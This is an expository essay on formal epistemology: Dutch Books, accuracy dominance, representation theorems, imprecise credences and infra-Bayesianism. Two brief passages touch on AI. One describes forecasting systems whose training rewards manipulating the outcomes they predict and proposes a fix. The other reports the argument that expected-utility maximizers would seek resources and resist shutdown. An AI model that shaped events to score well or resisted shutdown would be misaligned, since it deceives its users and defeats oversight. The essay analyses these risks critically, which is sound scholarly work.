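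Another defence goes back to Ramsey, who considered someone who has to think the same way about all yellow toadstools. Ramsey wrote that his best credence that a given one is unwholesome is the proportion of them that are. Robbie Williams and Pettigrew turned this into a test for accuracy measures. If an agent must give the same credence to three propositions, two of which are true, a good measure should rank 2/3 as the most accurate choice. The Brier score does, but the sum of the distances between credences and truth values ranks 1 highest. Williams and Pettigrew showed that the continuous, additive measures that always pass this test are exactly the strictly proper ones.

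Levinstein's own defence is practical, and uses a theorem of Mark Schervish. The idea is to judge a credence by how much it would cost the agent, on average, over the decisions it might have to make. Suppose someone will offer the agent a dollar ticket on rain at a random price, with every price from 0 to 1 dollar equally likely. The agent buys if the price is below its credence $x$. If it rains, its mistake was to refuse the tickets priced above $x$, and if it stays dry, its mistake was to buy the ones priced below $x$. The average losses are

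$$\int_x^1 (1 - t)\,dt = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^x t\,dt = \frac{x^2}{2}$$

which is half the Brier penalty in each case. If some prices are likelier than others, the result is a different strictly proper measure, as long as no range of prices is ruled out. This seems to me the most convincing account of why anyone would care about these measures in particular, but it can't serve as an independent argument for probabilism. Levinstein assumes from the start that the agent is coherent, on the ground that it would otherwise be open to Dutch Books.

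### Which coherent credences are better?

Aaron Bronfman raised a different problem that arises even if every legitimate measure is strictly proper. There are many such measures, and the credences that dominate a given incoherent function can differ from one measure to another. Pettigrew's example is Phil, who has credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. Phil might use the logarithmic score, which penalizes a credence by the negative logarithm of the confidence it gave to the truth. By that score, the coherent functions that dominate Phil's assign the proposition a credence between about 0.849 and 0.859. By another common measure, the spherical score, the range is about 0.839 to 0.848. These ranges don't overlap, and Pettigrew notes that no credence function, coherent or not, dominates Phil's by both measures. If Phil is unsure which measure is right, any change he makes might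 turn out to be for the worse.

Pettigrew's solution is to allow only one measure. He argues that the distance from one credence function to another should equal the distance back, which leaves only the Brier score. Joyce thinks no solution is needed, because an argument can show that Phil is irrational without identifying what he should believe instead. Levinstein also doubts that the objection succeeds. The objection is even weaker for a forecasting system whose designer has chosen one strictly proper score to judge it by, because it is then clear which measure applies.

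Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson pointed out that the dominating credences may fit the evidence worse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. By the Brier score, every credence function that dominates this one assigns heads a credence other than 0.7, and the coherent ones all assign it between about 0.53 and 0.57. The agent could adopt a dominating function only by ignoring what it knows about the coin.

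Pettigrew (2013), in *Accuracy and Evidence*, considers treating fit with the evidence as a side constraint on the choice of credences. If the agent may consider only functions that give heads 0.7, nothing dominates a credence of 0.6 in tails, because lowering it helps if the coin lands heads and hurts if it lands tails. But his later replies to commentators suggest a way out. Naming 99 was excusable because the better options had *the same* fault. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have a fault, since they disregard the known chance, but nothing dominates them. On that view the original credences are still irrational, even though the agent shouldn't adopt the ones that show it. (It should adopt 0.7 and 0.3, which don't dominate the original pair but have a lower expected penalty by the known chances, 0.42 against 0.51.)

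### Importance and infinity

An inaccuracy measure can give more weight to propositions that matter more, as long as the weights are fixed. In a 2018 paper, Levinstein argued that importance can itself depend on the facts. For example, propositions about a certain person's well-being matter a great deal to you if you meet and fall in love, but hardly at all if you never meet. Weights that vary in this way can make the measure no longer strictly proper, in which case the dominance argument fails.

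Suppose, for instance, that errors about a proposition count double in worlds where it is true. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain then have a penalty of 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, whether or not it rains. Credences of 2/3 and 2/3 have a penalty of 2 × 1/9 + 4/9, or about 0.67, so the incoherent pair dominates the coherent one. One could reasonably reply that this penalty measures how much an error matters, not how large it is, but anyone who makes this reply has to explain why fixed weights are acceptable. Engineers do use unequal weights like these, for example when missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm. The outputs of a system trained that way are not safe to read as credences without a correction.

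A set of opinions can also be too large for the theorem. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (Kelley 2020) extends the first half of it to countably many propositions, as many as there are whole numbers. Every incoherent credence function is still weakly dominated by a coherent one, and strictly dominated if its own penalty is finite in every world. But some coherent functions are now dominated too. Suppose an agent has credence $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ that an unknown whole number is at least $N$, for $N$ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These credences are coherent. Whatever the number is, all but finitely many of the propositions are false, and the penalties for the false ones form a sum like 1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 + ..., which is infinite. An agent that was certain the number was 0 would have a finite penalty in every world, so it would dominate the first agent, even though it could be wrong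 by any amount.

Here the accuracy argument does count against a coherent prior, but only under some ways of adding up infinitely many penalties. Sean Walsh gave the first proposition a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, which keeps the total finite. With those weights, nothing dominates any coherent function. Because the fault disappears when the weights change, it is weak evidence that something is wrong with the credences.

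### When beliefs change the facts

The dominance argument compares credences while holding the world fixed. Hilary Greaves, Michael Caie and Catrin Campbell-Moore have studied cases where that makes no sense, because what the agent believes affects what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a mind reader who controls whether a proposition X is true. You have credences only in X and in its negation. The mind reader follows these rules:

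- If your credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, she makes X true.
- If you have any other credences, and your credence in X is above 0.5, she makes X false.
- If you have any other credences, and your credence in X is 0.5 or lower, she makes X true.

Credences of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X are incoherent, and the coherent pair 0.85 and 0.15 dominates them. If X is true, the incoherent pair has a Brier penalty of 0.05 and the coherent pair 0.045. If X is false, the penalties are 1.45 and 1.445. But if you switch to the coherent pair, the mind reader makes X false, and your penalty rises from 0.05 to 1.445. The lowest penalty you can get with any coherent pair is 0.50, from credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which is ten times the incoherent pair's penalty.

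Joyce and Pettigrew accept this result. They say that dominance reasoning is sound only when your choice doesn't influence the world, and that in this case 0.8 and 0.1 are the only credences that escape criticism. On their view, probabilism holds only where beliefs don't affect the facts. Jason Konek and Levinstein want to keep probabilism in every case. They think that different decision rules govern actions and beliefs, because an action is supposed to change the world to suit the agent, whereas a belief is supposed to fit the world as it is. On this view, adopting credences because of what they will bring about is a kind of bribery. Caie and Selim Berker conclude instead that we should give up the accuracy argument.

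Konek and Levinstein's reply has some appeal when applied to people, who usually can't choose their beliefs for the sake of a reward. It is less reassuring about a trained system, because if training rewards low penalties, it does so whether the forecasts become more accurate or the world changes to match them.

### Forecasts that influence outcomes

This problem can arise without a mind reader. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts, as forecasts of elections, traffic and bank failures may do. Strict propriety does not prevent the problem in such cases, because it is defined on the assumption that the forecast does not change the probability of the event.

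Suppose that depositors read a forecasting system's published credence that a bank will fail, and that the chance of failure is 0.2 plus half of that credence. The only forecast that is correct after depositors react to it is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected Brier penalty, counting only the credence in failure, is 0.24. If the system publishes 0 instead, the forecast is wrong, because the chance of failure is then 0.2, but it scores better, with an expected penalty of 0.20.

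The system may even do better by being incoherent. Suppose it also has a credence that the bank will survive, which depositors never see. Among coherent pairs, a credence of 0 in failure and 1 in survival has the lowest expected total penalty, 0.40. But when the credence in failure is 0, the chance of survival is 0.8, so a credence of 0.8 in survival lowers the expected total to 0.36. The coherent pair 0.1 and 0.9 dominates this incoherent pair, since its total penalty is 0.02 lower whether the bank fails or survives. But if the system adopted that coherent pair, the chance of failure would rise to 0.25 and the expected total penalty to 0.42.

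If the public reacts differently, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose depositors would leave their money alone if the published credence in failure were 0.05, making the chance of failure 0.05, but would rush to withdraw it if the credence were 0.95, making the chance 0.95. Both forecasts are coherent, match the resulting chance, and have the same expected penalty, so accuracy gives the system no reason to prefer the one under which the bank would probably survive.

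Whether any of this affects a real system depends largely on how its designers train it. If they score it on an archive of past events, its forecasts can't have influenced the outcomes, so the dominance argument applies. The problem arises when they score it on events that happen after people have read its forecasts. They could remove the incentive to influence outcomes by withholding some forecasts at random and scoring only those. The system would then learn to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecasts. In the bank example, it would forecast a 0.2 chance of failure if withholding a forecast has the same effect as publishing a forecast of 0, but publishing 0.2 would raise the chance to 0.3.

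## Must an agent that avoids dominated choices hold one definite prior?

The betting and accuracy theorems concern faults in an agent's credences. Representation theorems start from its preferences. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent's choices maximize expected utility under some probability function, called its as-if prior. An agent can have an as-if prior even if it has never thought about probabilities. Several writers on AI have argued that any agent competent enough to avoid wasteful choices will satisfy the axioms. If so, every such agent has an as-if prior, though it may not match what the agent believes.

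### From preferences to probabilities

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 is about preferences between acts, where an act is a list of the outcomes that the agent would get in each possible state of the world. His main axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
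- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, it doesn't matter to the agent's preference what that shared outcome is.
- State-independence: how good an outcome is doesn't depend on the state in which the agent gets it.

With a few more technical axioms, which require a very large supply of states and acts, Savage derives exactly one probability function, and a utility function whose zero and unit are arbitrary. The derivation works like a measurement in which we offer the agent a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if someone draws a red ball from an urn, and vary the proportion of red balls until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when 30% of the balls are red, its probability of rain is 0.3. This works only if the prize is worth as much to the agent when it rains as when it doesn't, which is why Savage needs the last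 axiom.

Any list of outcomes counts as an act for Savage, so the agent needs preferences about acts as odd as one that leaves it sunburnt if it rains all day. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey avoided this by having the agent rank propositions, according to how much it would welcome the news that they were true. The desirability of "X or Y", for incompatible X and Y, is then an average of their desirabilities weighted by their probabilities. The ranking still has to be complete and transitive, and it usually fits more than one probability function. Suppose that rain and no rain each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities of −1 and 1. Now replace every probability $P$ and desirability $D$ with

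$$P' = P(1 + 0.2D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D' = \frac{D}{1 + 0.2D}$$

Rain now has probability 0.4 and desirability −1.25, and no rain has probability 0.6 and desirability 0.83. Yet the ranking of propositions is unchanged, because $D'$ rises whenever $D$ does. The ranking determines the probabilities only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

The physicist Richard Cox derived probabilities without mentioning preferences. He assumed that an agent gives each proposition a number for its plausibility, that the number for "not X" depends only on the number for X, and that the number for "X and Y" depends only on the number for X and the number for Y given X. If the numbers also respect logical equivalence and vary smoothly enough, some rescaling turns them into probabilities. For example, an agent might use the squares of ordinary probabilities, and so give heads and tails 0.25 each.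 Taking square roots turns these into probabilities of 0.5. But if the agent used its original numbers as betting prices, it would sell a $1 ticket on heads and a $1 ticket on tails for a total of 50 cents, then owe a dollar however the coin landed. Cox's theorem shows that the agent's numbers carry the same information as probabilities, but it doesn't show that the agent uses them well. Cox also assumed from the start that any two propositions are comparable in plausibility, because he gave every proposition a number.

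### The complete class theorem

Of the results usually cited in this debate, the one that most directly connects dominated choices with priors is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It starts with a list of possible states and the utility of each option in each state, but no probabilities for the states. In the simplest version there are finitely many states and options, and the agent may also pick between options at random. An option then escapes domination if and only if some prior makes it best. (It escapes even weak domination if and only if some prior that gives every state a positive probability makes it best.)

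Suppose there are two states. Option A is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second, or (10, 0) for short. Option B is worth (0, 10), and option C is worth (4, 4). Neither A nor B dominates C, since each is worse than C in one state. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B gives an expected utility of 5 in each state, which is better than C's 4. As the theorem requires, no prior supports C. If the first state has probability $p$, A's expected utility is $10p$ and B's is $10(1-p)$, so at least one of them is always 5 or more.

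Now let C be worth (6, 6). No mixture of A and B is worth more than 6 in both states, and C is best whenever

$$10p \leq 6 \quad \text{and} \quad 10(1-p) \leq 6$$

that is, for any prior between 0.4 and 0.6 on the first state. An agent that chooses C therefore acts as if its prior were somewhere in that range. But A and B are undominated too. A prior of 0.6 or more supports A, and one of 0.4 or less supports B.

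Under the theorem, every undominated choice thus maximizes expected utility for some prior, but the theorem gives no reason to favor one prior over another. The frequency learner, the fixed-odds agent and the switch-expecting agent each give some credence to every finite sequence of prints, so if they maximize expected utility in a choice whose outcome depends on such a sequence, no alternative even weakly dominates their choice.

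The result also assumes that the agent values a coin toss between 10 and 0 at exactly 5, and that it can put a number on every outcome and so compare any two.

### The same choices with another prior

Even if we knew every choice that an agent would make, we might not be able to work out its prior. For example, an agent with a prior of 1/2 on each of two states would make the same choices if its prior were 1/3 and 2/3 and all its utilities in the first state were doubled, because every option's expected utility would be multiplied by 4/3.

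| Option | Original utilities | Expected utility, prior 1/2 and 1/2 | Rescaled utilities | Expected utility, prior 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | (20, 0) | 6.67 |
| B | (0, 10) | 5 | (0, 10) | 6.67 |
| C | (6, 6) | 6 | (12, 6) | 8 |

Every expected utility is now a third higher, so the agent makes the same choices as before, including choices between mixtures. The priors that support C now range from 0.25 to about 0.43. Any prior that gives both states a positive probability can replace any other, with a suitable rescaling.

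This happens because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. A homeowner who won't pay much for flood insurance may think a flood is unlikely, or he may expect to have little use for money after one. Savage's state-independence axiom rules out the second explanation. The problem is worse if preferences are incomplete. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, finds that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves a set of expected-utility functions whose utilities may vary by state, and that separating every function in the set into probabilities and utilities requires a stronger state-independence axiom.

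A designer who has written down an agent's utility function can infer the agent's as-if prior from its choices. With a trained system whose values nobody wrote down, an observer can't tell from choices alone whether the system thinks a state is unlikely or cares little about what happens in it.

### Will capable AI maximize expected utility?

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that self-improving systems would remove any "vulnerabilities" that wasted their resources, and would therefore come to maximize expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a family of theorems lets us view an agent as having consistent probabilities and utilities if it isn't visibly defeating its own purposes. The argument matters in AI safety because many researchers think expected utility maximizers would seek resources and resist being shut down.

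In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem shows that avoiding dominated choices requires one definite prior. The theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey aren't about dominated strategies. Neither is the older expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which takes probabilities as given. Dutch Book theorems involve sure losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. Cox's theorem isn't about preferences either. Wald's theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences.

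Completeness requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent offered two things has to do something, but choosing one doesn't show that it has a preference or is indifferent. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Someone else might still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

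Critics of gaps reply that an agent with one can end up worse off after a series of trades. Suppose it swaps the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either. It has lost a dollar. Thornley points out that its preferences never forced it to make both swaps. It could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, this policy protects it from all such losses without ever making it act against a preference.

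Some readers replied that theorems always have conditions, and that an informal summary needn't list them all. One of them offered a short theorem about an agent that can put a price on any move between possible worlds. If the agent would pay to move from one world to a second and from the second to a third, and would then return to the first for free, a trader can drain its money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and that an agent can avoid cycles and still have gaps in its preferences. By the end they largely agreed about the mathematics but still disputed whether anyone had made the mistake that Thornley described.

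Another objection is that if an agent may care about anything, all behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Defenders answer that the theorems do rule out some behaviour once we assume that the system wants more of some resource, such as money or energy. That seems right, but this assumption about the system's values doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

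### Trading away the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that an agent with preferential gaps has a reason to get rid of them. Their example is a pair of people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both want to. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy, while David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

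A simplified version shows how a contract helps them. With probability 1/2 they will have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, and with probability 1/2 they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Without a contract, one of them vetoes each swap, so David expects a utility of 2 and John 1.5. If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, David expects 2.5 and John 2. In effect, the contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. If the probability of starting with anchovy is 3/4 instead, they can get the same effect by always accepting anchovy but accepting pepperoni only one time in three.

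The argument works best for an agent whose designer or training settles its preferences in advance, taking later trades into account. Wentworth and Lorell don't present it as rigorous. They note that the two people look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that the contract may fail if they disagree about which offers are likely.

The right contract depends on the probabilities of the offers. If John and David know only that the probability of the second situation lies between 1/4 and 3/4, no contract of this kind benefits both of them across the whole range. So the argument can give an agent with definite credences a reason to complete its preferences, but it can't show that an agent should have definite credences.

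### When the as-if prior isn't a belief

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2024 that even a successful argument from dominated strategies would show at most that we can model an agent's behaviour as that of a Bayesian with some prior and utility function. The agent needn't have used that prior to decide, and the prior may have nothing to do with what the agent believes on reflection.

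Suppose an agent choosing between A, B and C has no opinion about which state is actual and picks the option with the best worst case. When C is worth (6, 6), the agent chooses C. Nothing dominates C, and an observer could report that the agent's prior on the first state is between 0.4 and 0.6, but the agent has no such prior. Another agent might pick C because it was last on the list, and the observer would report the same range.

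An as-if prior is still useful for predicting what an agent will do in similar situations, but it doesn't help in deciding what the agent should believe, because every undominated choice has one and it can be found only after the agent has chosen. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that an agent's beliefs must rest partly on principles unrelated to performance, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. They also think the agent doesn't need to have a single prior.

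### Imprecise credences

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who takes things out of a bag in front of you: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It's hard to see why your credence that the next object will also be toothpaste should be 54% and not 18% or 91%. A natural suggestion is that it should be a range, such as 10% to 80%. Mahtani lists many versions of this idea, the oldest from John Maynard Keynes in 1921. In the usual formal version, imprecise credences are a set of probability functions, and the agent updates all of them when it gets new evidence.

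Peter Walley held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little information, and Joyce that precise numbers are the wrong response to unspecific evidence. Supporters of imprecise credences therefore see them as a response to the evidence, not a concession to limited brainpower. After the device has printed ten 1s, an agent whose set contains only the initial priors of the three example agents has credences of 0.009, 0.5 and 0.917 in another 1, without having had to decide which of the three was right.

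But it does have to decide what to do, and the functions in its set may recommend different options. Suppose its credence in the first of the two states runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and C is again worth (4, 4). The expected utility of A then runs from 1 to 8 and that of B from 2 to 9, while C is worth 4 throughout. If the agent can't randomize, the four best-known rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | What it permits | Options permitted |
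|---|---|---|
| Maximality | any option that no single alternative beats under every function in the set | A, B and C |
| E-admissibility | any option that is best under at least one function | A and B |
| Gamma-maximin | the option with the highest minimum expected utility | C |
| Interval dominance | any option whose maximum is at least as high as every alternative's minimum | A, B and C |

If the agent can toss a coin between A and B, the toss is worth 5 under every function, and all four rules reject C.

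### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks no rule of this kind is acceptable. He imagines an agent that cares only about money and knows that someone will offer it two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

Suppose the agent's credence in H is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. A precise agent would take bet A if its credence were below 0.6 and bet B if its credence were above 0.4, so it would always take at least one of them. The imprecise agent's range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so a permissive rule allows it to turn down bet A and then bet B, missing the sure gain from taking both. Elga finds this plainly irrational, though he admits that he has no further argument for those who disagree.

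A stricter rule would have the agent bet at the midpoint of its range, 0.45, and so value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it's strange that the same evidence should support a price of exactly $45.

The agent could also narrow its range after each choice, so that turning down bet A left it with credences of 0.6 to 0.8. Elga objects that choosing a jacket would then require it to change its mind about the weather. (Elga isn't arguing for uniqueness. He allows that two agents with the same evidence might have different credences, so long as each has precise ones.)

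Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that one rule, Gamma-maximin, escapes his argument. Under this rule, an agent that looks ahead and has no idea how likely H is will take both bets. It foresees that if it takes bet A, it can secure $5 by also taking bet B, and that if it turns down bet A, it will also turn down bet B and gain nothing.

But Gamma-maximin can make an agent pay to avoid information. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that a coin landed heads and credence ranging from 0.1 to 0.8 in an unrelated proposition Y. Someone will soon offer it a ticket that pays a dollar on heads for 40 cents, an expected gain of 10 cents. Before that, a friend offers to tell it whether "the coin landed heads" and "Y is true" have the same truth value. If they do, its credence in heads becomes its credence in Y, from 0.1 to 0.8. If they don't, it becomes its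 credence in not-Y, from 0.2 to 0.9. Either way, the ticket's worst-case expected value falls below 40 cents, so the agent would refuse it. The agent would therefore pay the friend up to 10 cents in advance not to tell it.

### Holding to a plan

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue against Elga that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. One way is to compare whole plans. Elga's case has four. Whether or not H is true, refusing both bets leaves the agent $5 worse off than taking both. The other three plans survive under maximality. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) shows that in larger problems the agent can find the surviving plans by working backwards from the last decision under maximality and E-admissibility,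 but not under interval dominance or Gamma-maximin.

The agent also has to keep to a surviving plan. If it refuses bet A and then considers bet B afresh, it may refuse again, even though taking both bets beat refusing both at the start. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule to prevent this, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and chooses one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. An agent that has refused bet A must therefore take bet B. Petersen proves that agents who use the rule avoid dominated plans even if their preferences are incomplete. The proofs assume precise beliefs, so they don't strictly cover imprecise credences, although the rule gives the right result in Elga's case.

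Elga would object that the rule makes bet B compulsory because of a bet that is no longer on offer. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Her beliefs about H and the possible payoffs from bet B are the same whether or not she refused bet A, so he can't see how rationality could require her to choose differently about B in the two cases. Brian Hedden defends the general view that what is rational for an agent now doesn't depend on its past attitudes. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that their proposal has this drawback. An agent that reconsiders its plans at every step must also exclude any plan that was dominated from its earlier point of view.

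I think Elga's objection is weaker against an artificial agent. Its designer chooses the whole policy before anyone offers either bet, and from that position a policy of refusing both is a mistake. To avoid refusing both, the program only needs to store a record of what it has refused.

Wentworth raises a different problem in his comments on Petersen's post. He says that once the agent has picked a plan, it will behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen had already discussed this in the post, using the example of a mule that can't rank hay and water. When the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water.

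The same thing happens with credences. Suppose someone will offer the agent a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, at every price from 1 to 99 cents, in random order. A plan to refuse the ticket at 30 cents and buy it at 50 is 20 cents worse, whatever happens, than a plan to do the reverse. So every undominated plan has a threshold price below which the agent buys and above which it refuses. An agent whose credences in H range from 0.1 to 0.8 can pick any threshold from 10 to 80 cents. If it picks 37, it will behave throughout the series like an agent whose credence is 0.37.

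One critic of Clifton and DiGiovanni argued on similar grounds that an as-if prior must at least lie within the agent's set of credences. The as-if prior here, 0.37, does lie within that set, but the agent doesn't believe it any more than 0.7, and a second copy of the same program might pick 70. If the copies also sell tickets, a bookmaker can exploit the difference between them, as with the company that owned two agents with different priors. The owner could prevent this by giving every copy the same threshold, but any number in the range would work.

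### Can a range be accurate?

The accuracy argument relied on a credence being a single number, and it's hard to extend to a range. One way to score a range is to average the Brier penalties of its two endpoints. The range from 0.1 to 0.8 then gets a penalty of 0.425 if H is true and 0.325 if H is false. A precise credence of 0.45 gets lower penalties in both cases, 0.3025 and 0.2025, so it dominates the range.

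A more generous measure might count only the endpoint closer to the truth. The range's penalties are then 0.04 and 0.01, so it dominates a precise credence of 0.5, whose penalty is 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. An agent with that credence would expect the range to be more accurate than its own opinion, which strict propriety was supposed to rule out. The range from 0 to 1 would also get a penalty of zero in both cases, even though it expresses no opinion.

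The problem in these examples is general. A precise credence in H has one Brier penalty if H is true and another if H is false, and the square roots of the two always add up to 1. If the square roots of a range's two penalties add up to more than 1, some precise credence does at least as well as the range in one case and better in the other. If they add up to less than 1, the range dominates some precise credence. If they add up to exactly 1, the range scores the same as some precise credence, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer the range.

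One could instead give a range a set of penalties, one for each function in it. But then there will often be no fact about whether the range is more or less accurate than a precise credence, so such a measure can't be used to argue for or against imprecise credences.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a detailed theory of imprecise credences for AI. It is meant for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can leave some features of the environment unspecified, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

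When the agent gets evidence, it updates its probabilities and also records how much expected utility its policy would have earned if the evidence had turned out differently. In the example of the coin and the unrelated proposition Y, the agent plans to buy the ticket on heads whatever its friend says, because that plan has an expected gain of 10 cents under every probability function in its set. If it then learns that the two propositions have the same truth value, buying the ticket contributes 0.5 × (10 − 40) = −15 cents to the plan's expected gain under the function with credence 0.1 in Y. But the agent's record also contains the 0.5 × (90 − 40) = 25 cents from the other possible answer, so the total is still 10 cents. The agent therefore buys the ticket as planned and has no reason to pay its friend to keep quiet.

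The designer still has to choose the set of hypotheses the agent starts with. For the digit-printing device, one designer might include all three example agents' priors and another might leave out the switch-expecting agent's. Neither the updating rule nor the choice rule would determine which designer was right.

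## Do the theorems exclude any coherent starting point?

The basic betting and accuracy theorems exclude no coherent starting point for an agent with opinions about finitely many propositions. The converse theorems show that a coherent agent is not vulnerable to a finite Dutch Book and that its credences are not even weakly dominated. The three example agents therefore pass both tests, as would an agent that was 99% confident that the device would print the binary digits of pi.

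Another proof can't change this, because the converses of the theorems have also been proved. Anyone who wants to fault a coherent prior has to count something else as a defect. Philosophers have tried losses that are expected or possible rather than certain, losses that require infinitely many bets, and losses on bets made at different times.

### How each prior rates the others

Under a strictly proper measure of accuracy, a coherent agent cannot improve its prior by asking which credences are likely to be most accurate, because its own credences always have the lowest expected penalty when it calculates the penalties from them. The table gives expected Brier penalties for the next print after ten 1s, adding the penalties for the credences in a 1 and in a 0.

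| Agent doing the calculation | Frequency learner's expected penalty | Fixed-odds agent's expected penalty | Switch-expecting agent's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency learner | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| Fixed-odds agent | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Switch-expecting agent | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The lowest number in each row is the agent's own. Each agent also expects its own initial prior over whole sequences of prints to receive the lowest penalty, so none has a reason, given its own beliefs, to swap its prior for another. It also wouldn't make sense to pick the agent that expects the lowest penalty for itself. The switch-expecting agent has the lowest, 0.02, only because it is so confident, and an agent that was certain of a falsehood would expect a penalty of zero.

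A coherent agent can still expect somebody else to be more accurate, such as an observer with more evidence. It can also expect this of the objective chances. Before the first print, the frequency learner has credence 1/2 in a 1 and expects a penalty of 0.50. If its credence matched the device's true chance $x$, its expected penalty would be $2x(1-x)$, which averages

$$\int_0^1 2x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{1}{3}$$

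But it doesn't know what $x$ is, so it can't adopt that credence.

### Deferring to chance

Requiring deference to chance does rule out some coherent credences. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, yet has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails. Lowering its credence in heads to 0.6 would reduce the expected penalty for that credence from 0.33 to 0.28 if the chance is 0.4, and from 0.25 to 0.24 if the chance is 0.6. The expected penalty falls in both cases even though neither credence is more accurate in every possible world.

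Pettigrew generalizes this into an argument for the Principal Principle, the norm that an agent's credence in a proposition, given its chance, should equal that chance. He assumes that an agent shouldn't choose an option if some particular alternative does better in expectation under every possible chance function. The simple version of the argument also requires each possible chance function to assign probability 1 to its being the correct one, which some theories of chance deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a full defence would have to explain why agents should defer to chances in this way.

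He also gives a betting version. The agent in the example will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. Its expected loss is 30 cents if the chance of heads is 40%, and 10 cents if the chance is 60%. But the agent gains 30 cents if the coin does land heads, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an expected loss is a less clear sign of irrationality than a sure loss.

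Even if rationality requires following the Principal Principle, the agent is still free to choose its credences about what the chances are. The fixed-odds agent can be certain that the chance of a 1 is always 1/2. The switch-expecting agent can have credence 0.9 that the chance of a 1 is 1 for ten prints and 0 after that. Both agents satisfy the principle, as does the frequency learner.

### Credences of zero

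In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny each proposed a stricter test for betting prices. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) reports that an agent's prices fail Shimony's test if, for some choice of stakes, the agent could lose but could not gain, even if it might also break even. Passing this test is usually called "strict coherence". For a coherent agent, it is equivalent to *regularity*, the requirement to give every open possibility a credence above 0. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* extends that equivalence to logics in which a statement can be partly true.

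The argument for regularity needs only one bet. Suppose an agent is certain that the device will print ten 1s and then only 0s. Its credence that the eleventh print will be a 1 is 0, so it considers zero a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on that outcome, and it will give the ticket away. The agent then owes a dollar if the eleventh print is a 1 and neither gains nor loses anything otherwise, so refusing to give the ticket away weakly dominates giving it away. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a post on M-Phi, calls this an "almost-Dutch Book".

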